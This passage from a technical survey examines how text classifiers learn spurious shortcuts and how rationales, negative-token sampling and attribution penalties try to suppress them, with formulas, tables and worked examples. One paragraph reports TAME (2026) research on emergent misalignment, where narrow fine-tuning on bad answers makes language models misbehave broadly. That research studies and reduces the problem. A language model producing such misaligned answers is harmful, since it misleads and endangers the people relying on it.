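| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
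| Frozen language model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on representations | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Frozen, with prompt vectors | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The penalty on parameters recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy on both tasks without any token labels, and lowered accuracy by less than two points on texts with the same bias. Token labels cost money and may be wrong, so counterexample supervision should be able to beat a baseline like this one. However, the test suits NFL because the shortcuts existed only in the fine-tuning data. Staying close to the original model cannot remove a bias the model already had, such as the deference to users' opinions that Matton and colleagues measured before any fine-tuning.

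### Comparing attention with human reading

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, look for words that receive more attention from the classifier than from a human reader. Recording eye movements is expensive, so they used EZ-Reader, a cognitive model that simulates how long a reader's eyes rest on each word. They calculated how strongly each token goes with a label twice, weighting it once by the classifier's attention and once by the simulated gaze. After rescaling both values to between 0 and 1, they defined

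$$\text{shortcut degree} = \frac{I_{\text{model}} - I_{\text{human}}}{I_{\text{model}}}$$

A token with a classifier value of 0.8 and a reader value of 0.2 has a shortcut degree of 0.75. If both values are 0.8, the degree is zero.

To test the labels, Ren and Xiong masked the 5% of tokens with the highest degree and retrained BERT. Accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest entailment, rose from 61.5% to 65.1%. A version that used only the classifier's attention reached 64.5%, so the simulated gaze added only 0.6 points on HANS. Its largest gain on any of the five test sets was 2.9 points. The experiment did not include a control that masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens, so some of the gain may come from masking in general.

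The full HuaSLIM system reached 70.1% on HANS. It trains a second copy of the classifier on the first copy's predicted probabilities, which it makes less confident for texts with many shortcut tokens. It also uses an attention loss to pull the attention weights towards the simulated gaze. Accuracy fell to 64.2% without the reduction in confidence and to 68.9% without the attention loss. The token labels were therefore more useful for reducing confidence on shortcut-heavy texts than for redirecting attention.

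Attention can also reveal a shortcut without a model of human reading. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names as shortcuts and found the attention heads that processed them. They then developed Head-based Token Attribution, which traces a premature decision in such a head back to the token that caused it.

### Shortcuts proposed by a language model

In UNMASK, published in August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to identify what a classifier should ignore. They gave it batches of unlabelled texts and asked for surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. The model had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so a pattern can cover more than one word, for example "the second sentence contains a negation" or "the two sentences share more than half their words".

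For MNLI, the language model generated 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested which of these were associated with a label, repeated the test on separate data, and kept the ten with the best overall scores.

The next test concerns the classifier rather than the data. It uses texts in which the cue is present but the true label is not the one associated with it, and measures how often the classifier predicts the associated label anyway:

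$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid \text{cue present},\ y \neq y_k)$$

Here $y_k$ is the associated label, $y$ the true label and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. Suppose 400 sentence pairs contain a negation but are not contradictions, and the classifier calls 60 of them (15%) contradictions. If it makes the same mistake on 180 of 3,600 comparable pairs without a negation (5%), the difference is about eight standard errors, so the cue passes.

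This test filtered out none of the ten cues for either BERT or RoBERTa. A high error rate also does not prove that the cue caused the errors, because pairs with a negation may be harder. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the cue while keeping the label, and a second language model checked the results. Of 100 accepted rewrites sampled, 94 had kept the correct label. A cue counted as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label.

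This step left nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The only cue that failed for both models was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Of the ten cues, it had the strongest association with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily rely on a cue that correlates strongly with a label. That may be right, but removing the cue shifted the probability by 7.4 points, slightly more than removing either of two cues that passed on BERT. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect.

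The rewriting test also cannot show that a classifier is wrong to rely on a cue. In the toxicity dataset CivilComments, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them, along with any other listed cues in the comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. But an insult is usually a good reason to call a comment toxic, and a comment without its insults may really be less toxic. In film reviews, by contrast, the statistical tests selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but removing them shifted the prediction by less than one point on average, presumably because the rewritten reviews still expressed the same opinion in other words.

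UNMASK found shortcuts in CivilComments that simple word counts missed. Six of its ten patterns contained group names, together covering six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had annotated, while the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to balance the data and retrain BERT's classification head. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% reported for hand-labelled groups.

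### Valid evidence outside the rationale

The methods so far assume that a classifier should ignore the tokens they mark as irrelevant. For tokens outside a rationale, this assumption holds only if the annotator marked all the evidence. The annotators of the film reviews in Carton and colleagues' comparison were never told to mark all of it. An annotator who has marked "a dreadful script" has no reason to mark "wooden acting" as well.

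Annotators can miss relevant tokens even when told to mark all of them. The annotators of the Wikipedia comments were told to mark every personal attack, but in one comment with two insults they marked only one. When Carton and colleagues removed the marked tokens from this comment, the probability that RoBERTa gave to its prediction fell by just 0.001, because the unmarked insult was still there. Training the classifier to ignore the unmarked tokens would teach it to ignore that insult.

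Another experiment suggests that the problem is common in classification tasks. Carton and colleagues randomly removed more and more words from the rationales. In the film reviews and Wikipedia comments, the rationale remained sufficient for the prediction even after many words were removed. Returning just a few of those words to the rest of the text was enough to restore the prediction from that text alone. Texts like these contain several reasons for the same label, so a rationale that misses a few words can leave strong evidence among the supposedly irrelevant tokens.

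Words outside a rationale can also be necessary context. In one fact-checking example, the claim is that the album "No Way Out" came out in 1997. The annotator marked the sentence containing the release date but did not mark the album's title, without which the date could belong to any album.

Carton and colleagues also trained and tested RoBERTa on the rationales alone. This was more accurate than using the full texts for long film reviews, but not for short review excerpts or Wikipedia comments. Discarding the rest of the text may therefore help most when there is a lot of it, even if the rationales are incomplete. Kamp and colleagues describe earlier results of learning from rationales as mixed, and incomplete rationales are one plausible reason.

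### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Some words correlate misleadingly with a label but are still needed to assign it correctly. Joshi and colleagues compare a director's name in a film review with "not" in a pair of sentences. Replacing the name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would leave the review positive. But a reader needs the "not" to tell whether a sentence stating that a difference "will not grow" contradicts one stating that it adds up over time.

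Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities. For a given word and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the given label. If replacing "not" changes the label of 70 out of 100 negative reviews, its probability of necessity is 0.7. If inserting it turns 40 out of 100 positive reviews negative, its probability of sufficiency is 0.4. Both probabilities are close to zero for a director's name.

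A classifier should ignore a word that is neither necessary nor sufficient. It should use a word like "not", but only together with the words around it.

The detection methods do not make this distinction. Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a word determines the sentiment, which is a question about sufficiency, so "no" is a reasonable answer for "not". Annotators in Chew and colleagues' study did confirm "not" as a spurious token in SST-2. Ren and Xiong treat "can't" as a spurious feature in one example, and UNMASK includes negation among its cues. If a developer used these lists to make label-preserving edits, removing "not" from "not good" would leave "good" labeled "negative".

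Joshi and colleagues tested how a classifier performs after it loses information about an irrelevant feature or a necessary one. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to MNLI sentence pairs so that it usually appeared with the label "neutral". The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences. They used an algorithm to remove the information about each feature from RoBERTa's internal representations. Removing the information about "!!" did not significantly affect accuracy, but removing the information about overlap caused a large drop on the difficult cases, in which the sentences share many words but the first does not entail the second.

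Balancing the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label is less drastic, but it does not make a necessary feature irrelevant. RoBERTa models trained on balanced pairs with high overlap still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the answer was entailment. The two groups require different skills. A pair with high overlap may only require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a pair with low overlap may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. The classifier lacks practice with the rarer combinations, and marking tokens to ignore does not provide it.

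Group names can be necessary too. A hostile statement may count as hate speech when it targets a religion but not when it targets a football club, so the name matters even though it does not determine the label. Suppressing such words can make a classifier miss more abuse. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called product of experts to reduce BERT's reliance on their ten patterns, and compared the result with the same method applied to the ten insults. For all eight groups, the version with their patterns was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones.

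### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in a language-understanding task "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". By their definition, a word is spuriously correlated with the label unless every label is equally likely when the word is present. This makes "amazing" as spurious as "pizza" in a restaurant review. They reason that context can reverse the meaning of any word, as "not" does in "not amazing", and that such reversals are more common in some datasets than in others. A classifier that depends on negation being rare has therefore not mastered the task.

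Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a causal test like Kaushik and colleagues' distinguishes "pizza" from "amazing". Changing the dish in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that correlation and causal influence can come apart in both directions. First, let half of the reviews be about pizza and half about sushi, and let half of all reviews be positive. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise, so that

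$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{2}$$

When α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, even though changing the dish in a review would not change its label.

For the opposite case, consider 100 reviews made up of four sentences, in ordinary proportions and then in balanced ones (the numbers are invented):

| Review | Label | Ordinary data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
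| The pizza was great. | positive | 45 | 25 |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing. | positive | 5 | 25 |
| The pizza was disappointing. | negative | 35 | 25 |
| The pizza wasn't great. | negative | 15 | 25 |

Of the reviews containing "great", 75% are positive in the ordinary data and 50% in the balanced data. Every other word in the balanced data also appears in positive reviews 50% of the time, so no single word predicts the label. But replacing "great" with "disappointing" still reverses the label every time. Only an exact balance removes all the correlations, and Eisenstein argues that such a balance becomes vanishingly rare as the grammar becomes more realistic.

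Gardner and colleagues' definition doesn't help in choosing which tokens to mark as irrelevant, because it covers nearly every word. They are right, though, that a classifier should not decide by one word alone. For example, *CausalSent* (2025) reports that "love" in the IMDB film reviews goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label but is misleading in some reviews, so a classifier should read it in context rather than ignore it.

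Eisenstein would target only words that are spurious by the causal test. Applying this test requires knowledge of the task, for instance that the actors' identity should not affect whether a review is positive. Even this test gives no reason to suppress "not", since adding or removing it can change the label, just as changing the adjective can.

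## How negative tokens are sampled from a text

A developer who has rationales but no reliable list of spurious tokens can build negative rationales by sampling tokens from each training text. The simplest method is to sample at random from the whole text, but this usually misses the shortcut and often includes tokens that justify the label. The developer can instead sample only from outside the rationale, use every token outside it, or pick the tokens that the classifier currently relies on most.

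### The odds of drawing a shortcut

Take a positive review of 20 tokens. An annotator has marked three of them as the rationale, and one of the other 17 is a spurious token such as "performances". The developer draws three different tokens from the whole text, so that the negative rationale is as long as the real one. It contains the shortcut with a probability of 3/20, or 15%. Of the 1,140 possible draws, 680 avoid the rationale completely, so the probability of drawing at least one rationale token is

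$$1 - \frac{\binom{17}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = 1 - \frac{680}{1140} \approx 0.40$$

A negative rationale from this review is therefore more than twice as likely to contain a genuine reason for the label as to contain the shortcut.

Sampling only from the 17 tokens outside the rationale removes the overlap, but it raises the chance of including the shortcut only to 3/17, or 18%. The sample can also still include genuine evidence, because annotators leave some of it unmarked. If two of the 17 tokens are evidence the annotator missed, a sample of three will include at least one of them 33% of the time.

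The odds depend on the lengths of the text and the rationale. Resck and colleagues, who sample from the whole text, used hate-speech posts from HateXplain, tweets with sentiment labels, and full-length film reviews. The table repeats the calculation for a text of average length from each dataset, rounded to whole tokens, and assumes one spurious token per text.

| Text | Tokens | Rationale tokens | Shortcut drawn from whole text | Shortcut drawn from outside rationale | Whole-text draw overlaps rationale |
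|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20 | 3 | 15% | 18% | 40% |
| HateXplain post | 24 | 3 | 13% | 14% | 34% |
| Tweet | 18 | 5 | 28% | 38% | 85% |
| Film review | 742 | 62 | 8% | 9% | over 99% |

The last column overstates the problem for film reviews. Nearly every draw from a review includes some rationale tokens, but on average they make up only about five of the 62 tokens drawn. For tweets, the average is 1.4 out of five, so more than a quarter of a typical negative rationale is real evidence.

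### The contrastive rationale loss

Resck and colleagues feed the rationale and each negative rationale to the classifier as if it were a complete text. Let $g(s)_y$ be the score that the classifier gives to class y for a set of tokens s, before it converts its scores into probabilities. The contrastive rationale loss is

$$\dot{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{e^{g(r_i)_{y_i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{g(s_{i,j})_{y_i}}}$$

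where $r_i$ is the rationale of text i and $y_i$ the correct label. The sets $s_{i,1}$ to $s_{i,m}$ are the rationale itself and m − 1 negative rationales. Most of the experiments use two negative rationales, so m is 3.

Suppose the rationale scores 2.0 for the correct class and the two negative rationales score 1.0 and 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. The rationale's share of that sum is 0.63, and the loss is −ln 0.63, or 0.46.

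The derivative with respect to a negative rationale's score equals its share of the sum. This is 0.23 for the one that scores 1.0 and 0.14 for the one that scores 0.5, so training pushes the higher-scoring one down about 1.6 times as hard. The derivative for the rationale is 0.63 − 1, or −0.37, so its score is pushed up by as much as the other two are pushed down together. If the first negative rationale contained a strong shortcut and scored 3.0 instead, the loss would be 1.37 and the two downward pushes would be 0.69 and 0.06. Although the tokens are drawn at random, the loss pushes down hardest on the ones the classifier relies on most.

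The loss depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.5 give the same loss of 0.46, even though both negative rationales now count strongly in favour of the label. A low loss requires the rationale to score higher than the random tokens, but the random tokens can still influence the prediction. For example, a classifier can keep a positive weight on "performances" and still have a low loss if its weight on "excellent" is large enough.

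A negative rationale that shares a word with the rationale can misdirect training. *Balancing Performance and Explanation Plausibility* (Resck, 2024) gives the example "This is a great movie!", with "great movie" as the rationale and "This a" and "This great" as the negative rationales. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one weight per word, and every weight starts at zero. Each of the three sets then has a share of one third. The derivative of the loss is −2/3 for the weight of "movie" but only −1/3 for that of "great", because "great" also occurs in a negative rationale. The first training step therefore raises the weight of "movie" twice as much. Other draws would contain "movie" instead, so over many texts the error should mostly average out and leave a weaker signal for every rationale word.

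### Small draws and the whole remainder

A developer could ensure that the shortcut is always included by using all 17 tokens outside the rationale as a single negative rationale. But training would then push the classifier to ignore the shortcut and the other 16 tokens equally.

An invented case shows the difference. The simple classifier from the last example now gives the rationale a total score of 2, the shortcut 2 and every other token zero. With one negative rationale per text, that negative rationale's share is 0.50 if it contains the shortcut and 0.12 if it doesn't, and every token in it is pushed down by that amount. Averaged over all possible draws from outside the rationale, the results are:

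| Tokens drawn | Chance of including the shortcut | Average push on the shortcut, relative to another token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4.2 times |
| 3 | 18% | 3.0 times |
| 10 | 59% | 1.5 times |
| all 17 | 100% | the same |

A small sample of negative tokens is less likely to include the shortcut than the whole remainder is, but it singles the shortcut out better when it is included. This second difference matters less when there are many training texts, because a word like "were" occurs under both labels and the training updates for it largely cancel out, while those for a shortcut add up. The two sets of tokens may also get different scores simply because one has three tokens and the other 17. Resck's negative rationales avoid this problem because they have the same length as the real one.

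### Redrawing the tokens in each epoch

Resck's implementation stores the negative rationales with each text, so every epoch (one pass through the training data) uses the same samples. A developer could instead draw new ones each epoch.

In the 20-token review, two stored draws from the whole text have a 28% chance of including the shortcut at least once, compared with 96% for two new draws in each of ten epochs. But 15% of the negative rationales contain the shortcut with either method, so the total training signal on it is about the same.

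Redrawing matters most for rare shortcuts. If a spurious word occurs in 1,000 such texts, the stored draws will include it in about 280 of them, which is enough. If it occurs in only five, there is a 20% chance that none of the stored draws includes it, and then it is never marked as irrelevant in the loss. Redrawing over ten epochs makes that chance negligible. It also prevents one unlucky draw from marking "great" as a wrong reason for the same text throughout training.

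Drawing new random tokens in every epoch may also help simply by reducing overfitting. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) replaced random input tokens with a mask symbol during training and got better results than with standard ways of preventing overfitting. This worked for sentiment analysis and language identification, and masking about 10% of the tokens was a good default. Their method uses no rationales, so an improvement over ordinary training is weak evidence that a classifier has learned anything from the choice of tokens. Experiments with redrawn negatives therefore need a random-token control.

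Resck and colleagues' experiments do not include such a control for their loss. It would replace the human rationale with random tokens, since the negative rationales are already random.

### Effects on accuracy and plausibility

In their main setup, Resck and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the final layer. They minimised a weighted sum of cross-entropy and the contrastive loss, with weights adding up to one. An optimisation algorithm chose a range of weightings (30 in the main case study), and the researchers picked by hand a model with a good balance of accuracy and plausibility.

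They measured plausibility by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every rationale token has a higher attribution than every non-rationale token. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to training with cross-entropy alone, using LIME as the attribution method. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small versions of BERT, and the third model is a logistic regression on word frequencies.

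| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, 2 negatives | Plausibility, 2 negatives | Accuracy, 5 negatives | Plausibility, 5 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.91 | +1.19 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.80 | +2.67 |
| HateXplain | Word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 | −9.45 | +7.79 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.28 | +0.61 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | +0.56 | +0.28 |
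| Film reviews | Word frequencies | +0.56 | +0.85 | +1.67 | +0.82 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.12 | +1.42 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.40 | +0.54 |
| Tweets | Word frequencies | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.24 | +0.23 |

Plausibility rose in every row, usually by a point or two. Accuracy hardly changed except in the word-frequency model for hate speech, where the contrastive loss had a weight of 0.998 and cross-entropy had almost none. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because Resck and colleagues chose the models using test results.

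Some effects were larger than the averages. About half of DistilBERT's hate-speech explanations already had a perfect plausibility score before the change, and plausibility rose by 3.3 points among the rest. For film reviews, the DistilBERT score rose only from about 11.4% to 11.9%. These explanations remained poor, since ranking the words at random would give about 8%, the share of words in the rationales.

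The size of the gain also depends on the attribution method. For the same trained BERT-Large model on HateXplain, plausibility rose by 2.5 points with LIME and 8.8 points with SHAP.

Five negative rationales were not clearly better than two. They gave a larger plausibility gain in five rows and a smaller one in four. In the 20-token review, three more draws would double the chance of catching the shortcut in at least one of them, from 28% to 56%. This extra coverage may have mattered little because the final layer applies the same weights to thousands of texts, and most common words turn up in some negative rationale anyway. (The selected models also used different loss weights, so the comparison is not exact.)

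### The evidence on shortcuts

Resck and colleagues did not test whether the higher plausibility came with less reliance on shortcuts. The closest they came was an out-of-distribution test in an appendix, where they ran the DistilBERT model trained on HateXplain on HatEval, a set of tweets with a stronger focus on hate speech against specific groups. They had expected an improvement there, reasoning that human reasons for a label generalise better than whatever else a model might pick up.

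Accuracy on HatEval rose by only 0.47 percentage points, while accuracy on HateXplain fell by 0.8 points. With another weighting, accuracy rose by 1.32 points on HatEval and fell by 3.64 points on HateXplain. The classifier transferred badly with or without the extra loss, with accuracy on HatEval of only about 56% to 60%. A gain this small from one pair of datasets could have many causes. It also fits Kamp and colleagues' finding that a different way of using rationales sometimes improved classification in a new domain, but not consistently across tasks and models.

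Resck and colleagues left shortcuts to future work on the grounds that changing them requires updating most or all of a model's weights. Later results suggest that this is too pessimistic for some shortcuts. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment with balanced CivilComments data, accuracy on the worst group was almost five points higher after retraining only BERT's final layer than after retraining the whole model. On MNLI, however, retraining only the final layer lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this failure to the patterns being syntactic and spread across three classes, so that a new final layer on a frozen model cannot reweight them. Negative rationales might therefore work on group names with the main setup but need full fine-tuning for shortcuts such as word overlap.

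No published study seems to have trained a classifier on randomly drawn negative rationales and then measured its accuracy on a flipped test set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later work. It also uses contrastive learning, but it chooses words by estimating each word's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues had used to separate words like "not" from directors' names. Words with high values count as causes of the sentiment and the rest as spurious. If the estimates are right, this should put fewer genuine reasons among the negatives than a random draw would. Because the selection rule is different, though, a success would not show that random draws work.

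### Using only the most influential other word

If the aim is to reduce reliance on a shortcut, drawing tokens that the classifier already ignores seems wasteful. A sampling rule can avoid them by checking the classifier's attributions first. In *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared a rule of this kind with one that treats all words outside the rationale as irrelevant. They used a convolutional network, an older type of model than BERT, and marked the rationales automatically with word lists.

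They measure attribution by salience, which is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to a word, divided by the total for all words in the text, so the saliences in a text add up to one. One loss pushes each rationale word towards an equal share of the salience. With three rationale words in the 20-token review, each should get a third, which leaves none for the other 17 tokens.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, called Order Loss, compares each rationale word only with the most salient word outside the rationale:

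$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i \in R} \min\left(\frac{s_i}{\max_{j \notin R} s_j} - 1,\; 0\right)^2$$

Here R is the rationale and $s_i$ is the salience of word i. If "performances" has a salience of 0.30 and the rationale words have 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the loss is 0.81. If the salience of "performances" falls to 0.10 and no other word outside the rationale exceeds 0.10, the loss is zero. The classifier can still use "performances" a little, along with any valid evidence that the annotation missed.

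That leniency improved accuracy on sentences from film reviews, which was 86.2% with Order Loss, 85.1% with equal shares and 84.7% with ordinary training. In a second task, finding words that signal an event, the F1 scores were 71.5, 70.5 and 69.8, in the same order. The equal-share loss had greatly reduced the salience of words for the people and things involved in an event, which are useful context. When Huang and colleagues deleted 30% of the rationale labels at random, the equal-share loss kept almost none of its advantage over ordinary training, while Order Loss did only slightly worse than before.

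These gains show that treating every unmarked word as irrelevant hurts accuracy when the rationales are incomplete. Because they are gains in ordinary accuracy, they do not show that the network relied less on shortcuts.

### Attribution-Guided Masking

Order Loss still needs rationales. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) instead uses the classifier's own attributions to choose which tokens to suppress.

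They had first hoped to predict from attributions how badly a classifier would do on a new source of text. Their attribution drift score compares the average attributions in two sources, $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_T$:

$$\text{ADS}(S,T) = 1 - \cos(\bar{a}_S, \bar{a}_T)$$

The score is near zero if the attributions follow the same pattern in both sources. High scores should have coincided with large losses of accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.21 with a separate model for each source and 0.007 with one model for both. It was 0.04 when the comparison was restricted to tokens that occur in both sources. Harkare and colleagues explain that these shared tokens are mostly general sentiment words like "great", whose attributions are stable, while the words that cause trouble occur in only one source and are therefore excluded. With only 12 pairs of sources, the experiment could have missed a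 moderate correlation, but it doesn't support using the score as a warning.

They then turned to changing the training itself. For each token, their method multiplies the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the token's final-layer representation by that representation and adds up the products to get an attribution $a_i$. It flags the tokens whose attributions, ignoring the sign, are above the 75th percentile for the text, which means five tokens out of 20. The penalty is the average squared attribution of the flagged set M:

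$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} a_i^2$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus 0.1 times this penalty. The full version of the method also replaces the flagged tokens and trains the model to represent the original and altered texts similarly. This second loss made no difference to the average result on the hardest test, and Harkare and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

The formula may have a limited effect on shortcuts because the penalty shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label. In a task with two classes, the derivative of the cross-entropy is proportional to the classifier's error, which is one minus the probability it gives to the correct label, so the squared attributions are proportional to the squared error. If that probability rises from 0.60 to 0.99, the penalty falls by a factor of 1,600, even if the same words decide the prediction.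 The classifier is often most confident on texts it gets right with the help of a shortcut, so these texts contribute very little to the penalty.

### The comparison with random tokens

Harkare and colleagues used four sources of English text: film reviews, Amazon reviews, hotel reviews and tweets. They trained RoBERTa on three sources at a time and tested it on the fourth, with eight random starts. Their measure is the absolute difference between the F1 scores on the training sources and on the new one. The table gives the average gap and its standard deviation over the eight runs:

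| New source | Penalty on flagged tokens, full method | Penalty on flagged tokens only | Full method with random tokens | No attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.017 ± 0.006 | 0.013 ± 0.001 | 0.016 ± 0.005 | 0.017 ± 0.004 |
| Amazon | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.019 ± 0.004 | 0.018 ± 0.004 | 0.022 ± 0.004 |
| Hotels | 0.031 ± 0.009 | 0.032 ± 0.010 | 0.033 ± 0.009 | 0.032 ± 0.009 |
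| Tweets | 0.244 ± 0.015 | 0.244 ± 0.023 | 0.261 ± 0.020 | 0.260 ± 0.028 |

On tweets, choosing tokens by attribution gave a gap of 0.244, compared with 0.261 for random tokens. The spreads overlap, and the difference is a little under two standard errors if the runs are independent, so a real effect is plausible but far from certain. On the other three sources the differences are tiny, and the full method did slightly worse than its random-token control on two.

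The gap can be a misleading measure. When Amazon was the new source, the classifier did better there than on its training sources, with an F1 of 0.935 against 0.914. Because the gap is an absolute difference, an even higher score on Amazon would have widened it and made the result look worse. A method can also narrow the gap by doing worse on the training sources. Fish, a method that aligns the training gradients of different sources, had a slightly larger gap than Attribution-Guided Masking on tweets (0.247) but a slightly higher F1 there (0.707 against 0.706).

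Invariant risk minimisation had a smaller gap on tweets, 0.238, although it varied more between runs. The comparison lacks a figure for ordinary fine-tuning on the same three sources. Plain RoBERTa's gap of 0.271 is an average over models that were each trained on a single source, so part of the improvement over it may come from more varied training data.

The random-token control also changes both which tokens are penalized and how strong the penalty is. Flagged tokens have the largest attributions by definition, so a penalty on them is larger than the same penalty on random tokens. Suppose five tokens in a text have an attribution of 0.4 and the other 15 have 0.1. The penalty on the flagged five is 0.16, while the penalty on five random tokens averages 0.05. Random tokens may have done worse because they were the wrong tokens, or because the penalty was only about a third as strong. Raising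 the weight of the random penalty to match would help to separate these explanations.

*TAME* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for high-attribution tokens over random ones in experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave more widely. After full fine-tuning, 8.6% of a Llama model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random 40% of the training signal lowered the rate to 8.0%, while removing the 40% of tokens with the highest attribution scores lowered it to 0.4%. For a Qwen model, the corresponding rates were 4.5%, 6.4% and 0.1%. Attributions can therefore locate the tokens responsible for an unwanted behaviour. But nearly everything the models learned from the high-scoring tokens was unwanted, whereas the words with high attributions in a classifier include the ones that should decide the label.

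### When the flagged tokens are good evidence

Attribution-Guided Masking flags a quarter of the tokens in every text, even if the text contains no shortcut. A high attribution shows that the classifier relies on a token, but not whether it should. If the classifier relies on the shortcut and all three rationale tokens in the 20-token review, the five flagged tokens will be those four and one other, so three of the five will be the right reasons for the label.

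The penalty also suppresses strong evidence more than weak evidence, because it squares the attributions and so its derivative is proportional to their size. If "excellent" has an attribution of 0.6 and "performances" 0.3, the penalty pushes the first down twice as strongly. Cross-entropy counteracts this, since the classifier must still use some words to predict the label, but if both words always accompany the same label, cross-entropy on a single source doesn't favour either one.

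Training on three sources at once may provide the missing information. "Excellent" predicts a positive label in reviews of films, products and hotels, while a director's name helps only with films. Cross-entropy should therefore restore the influence of "excellent" more strongly than that of the name after the penalty has reduced both. This could explain why the method did not damage ordinary accuracy, with F1 scores above 0.91 on the training sources throughout. If so, the method would be riskier with only one source, which Harkare and colleagues did not test.

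Ravuru and Srivastava's work on sentiment suggests that treating good evidence as a shortcut may do little harm. Their statistical tests flagged sentiment words in IMDb reviews, and they debiased BERT as if those words were spurious. Accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.9% with one method and to 92.0% with another. However, neither method directly penalises the classifier for using the words. Long reviews also usually express an opinion in several ways, while a tweet may contain only one word that justifies its label.

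A developer with rationales could reduce the danger by removing rationale tokens from the flagged set, as Order Loss effectively does. In the example, this would leave two flagged tokens, the shortcut and one other, so half would be spurious, compared with one in 17 of all tokens outside the rationale. Evidence that the rationale doesn't mark would still be at greater risk than under random sampling, because the classifier probably relies on it.

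Harkare and colleagues' examples do not show whether their method suppresses the right tokens. In several tweets, plain RoBERTa had high attributions for user names, numbers and slang. After training with the penalty, the attributions were much flatter, and the prediction for one of the tweets changed from wrong to right. But a penalty on the largest attributions will flatten them whether they belong to user names or to sentiment words, and the examples use the same attribution measure as the penalty. A more direct test would be to swap the user names in many tweets and count how many predictions change.

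## Penalising attribution on irrelevant tokens

Attribution-Guided Masking penalises the tokens that a classifier relies on most, whether or not they are good evidence. A developer who knows which tokens are irrelevant can penalise only those. Ross and colleagues did this with image features in 2017, and other researchers soon adapted the penalty to text, mainly to stop classifiers from treating the names of social groups as signs of abuse.

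### The penalty in a linear case

Ross and colleagues' loss has three terms:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\ln \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \ln \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, the mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise, so the term penalises only the gradients (derivatives) of the output with respect to irrelevant features. The third term is a ridge penalty, which keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small.

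The loss shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features but is not designed to enlarge those of relevant ones. When a classifier is confident, a small change to any one feature may barely affect the output, so even a relevant feature can have a small gradient, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

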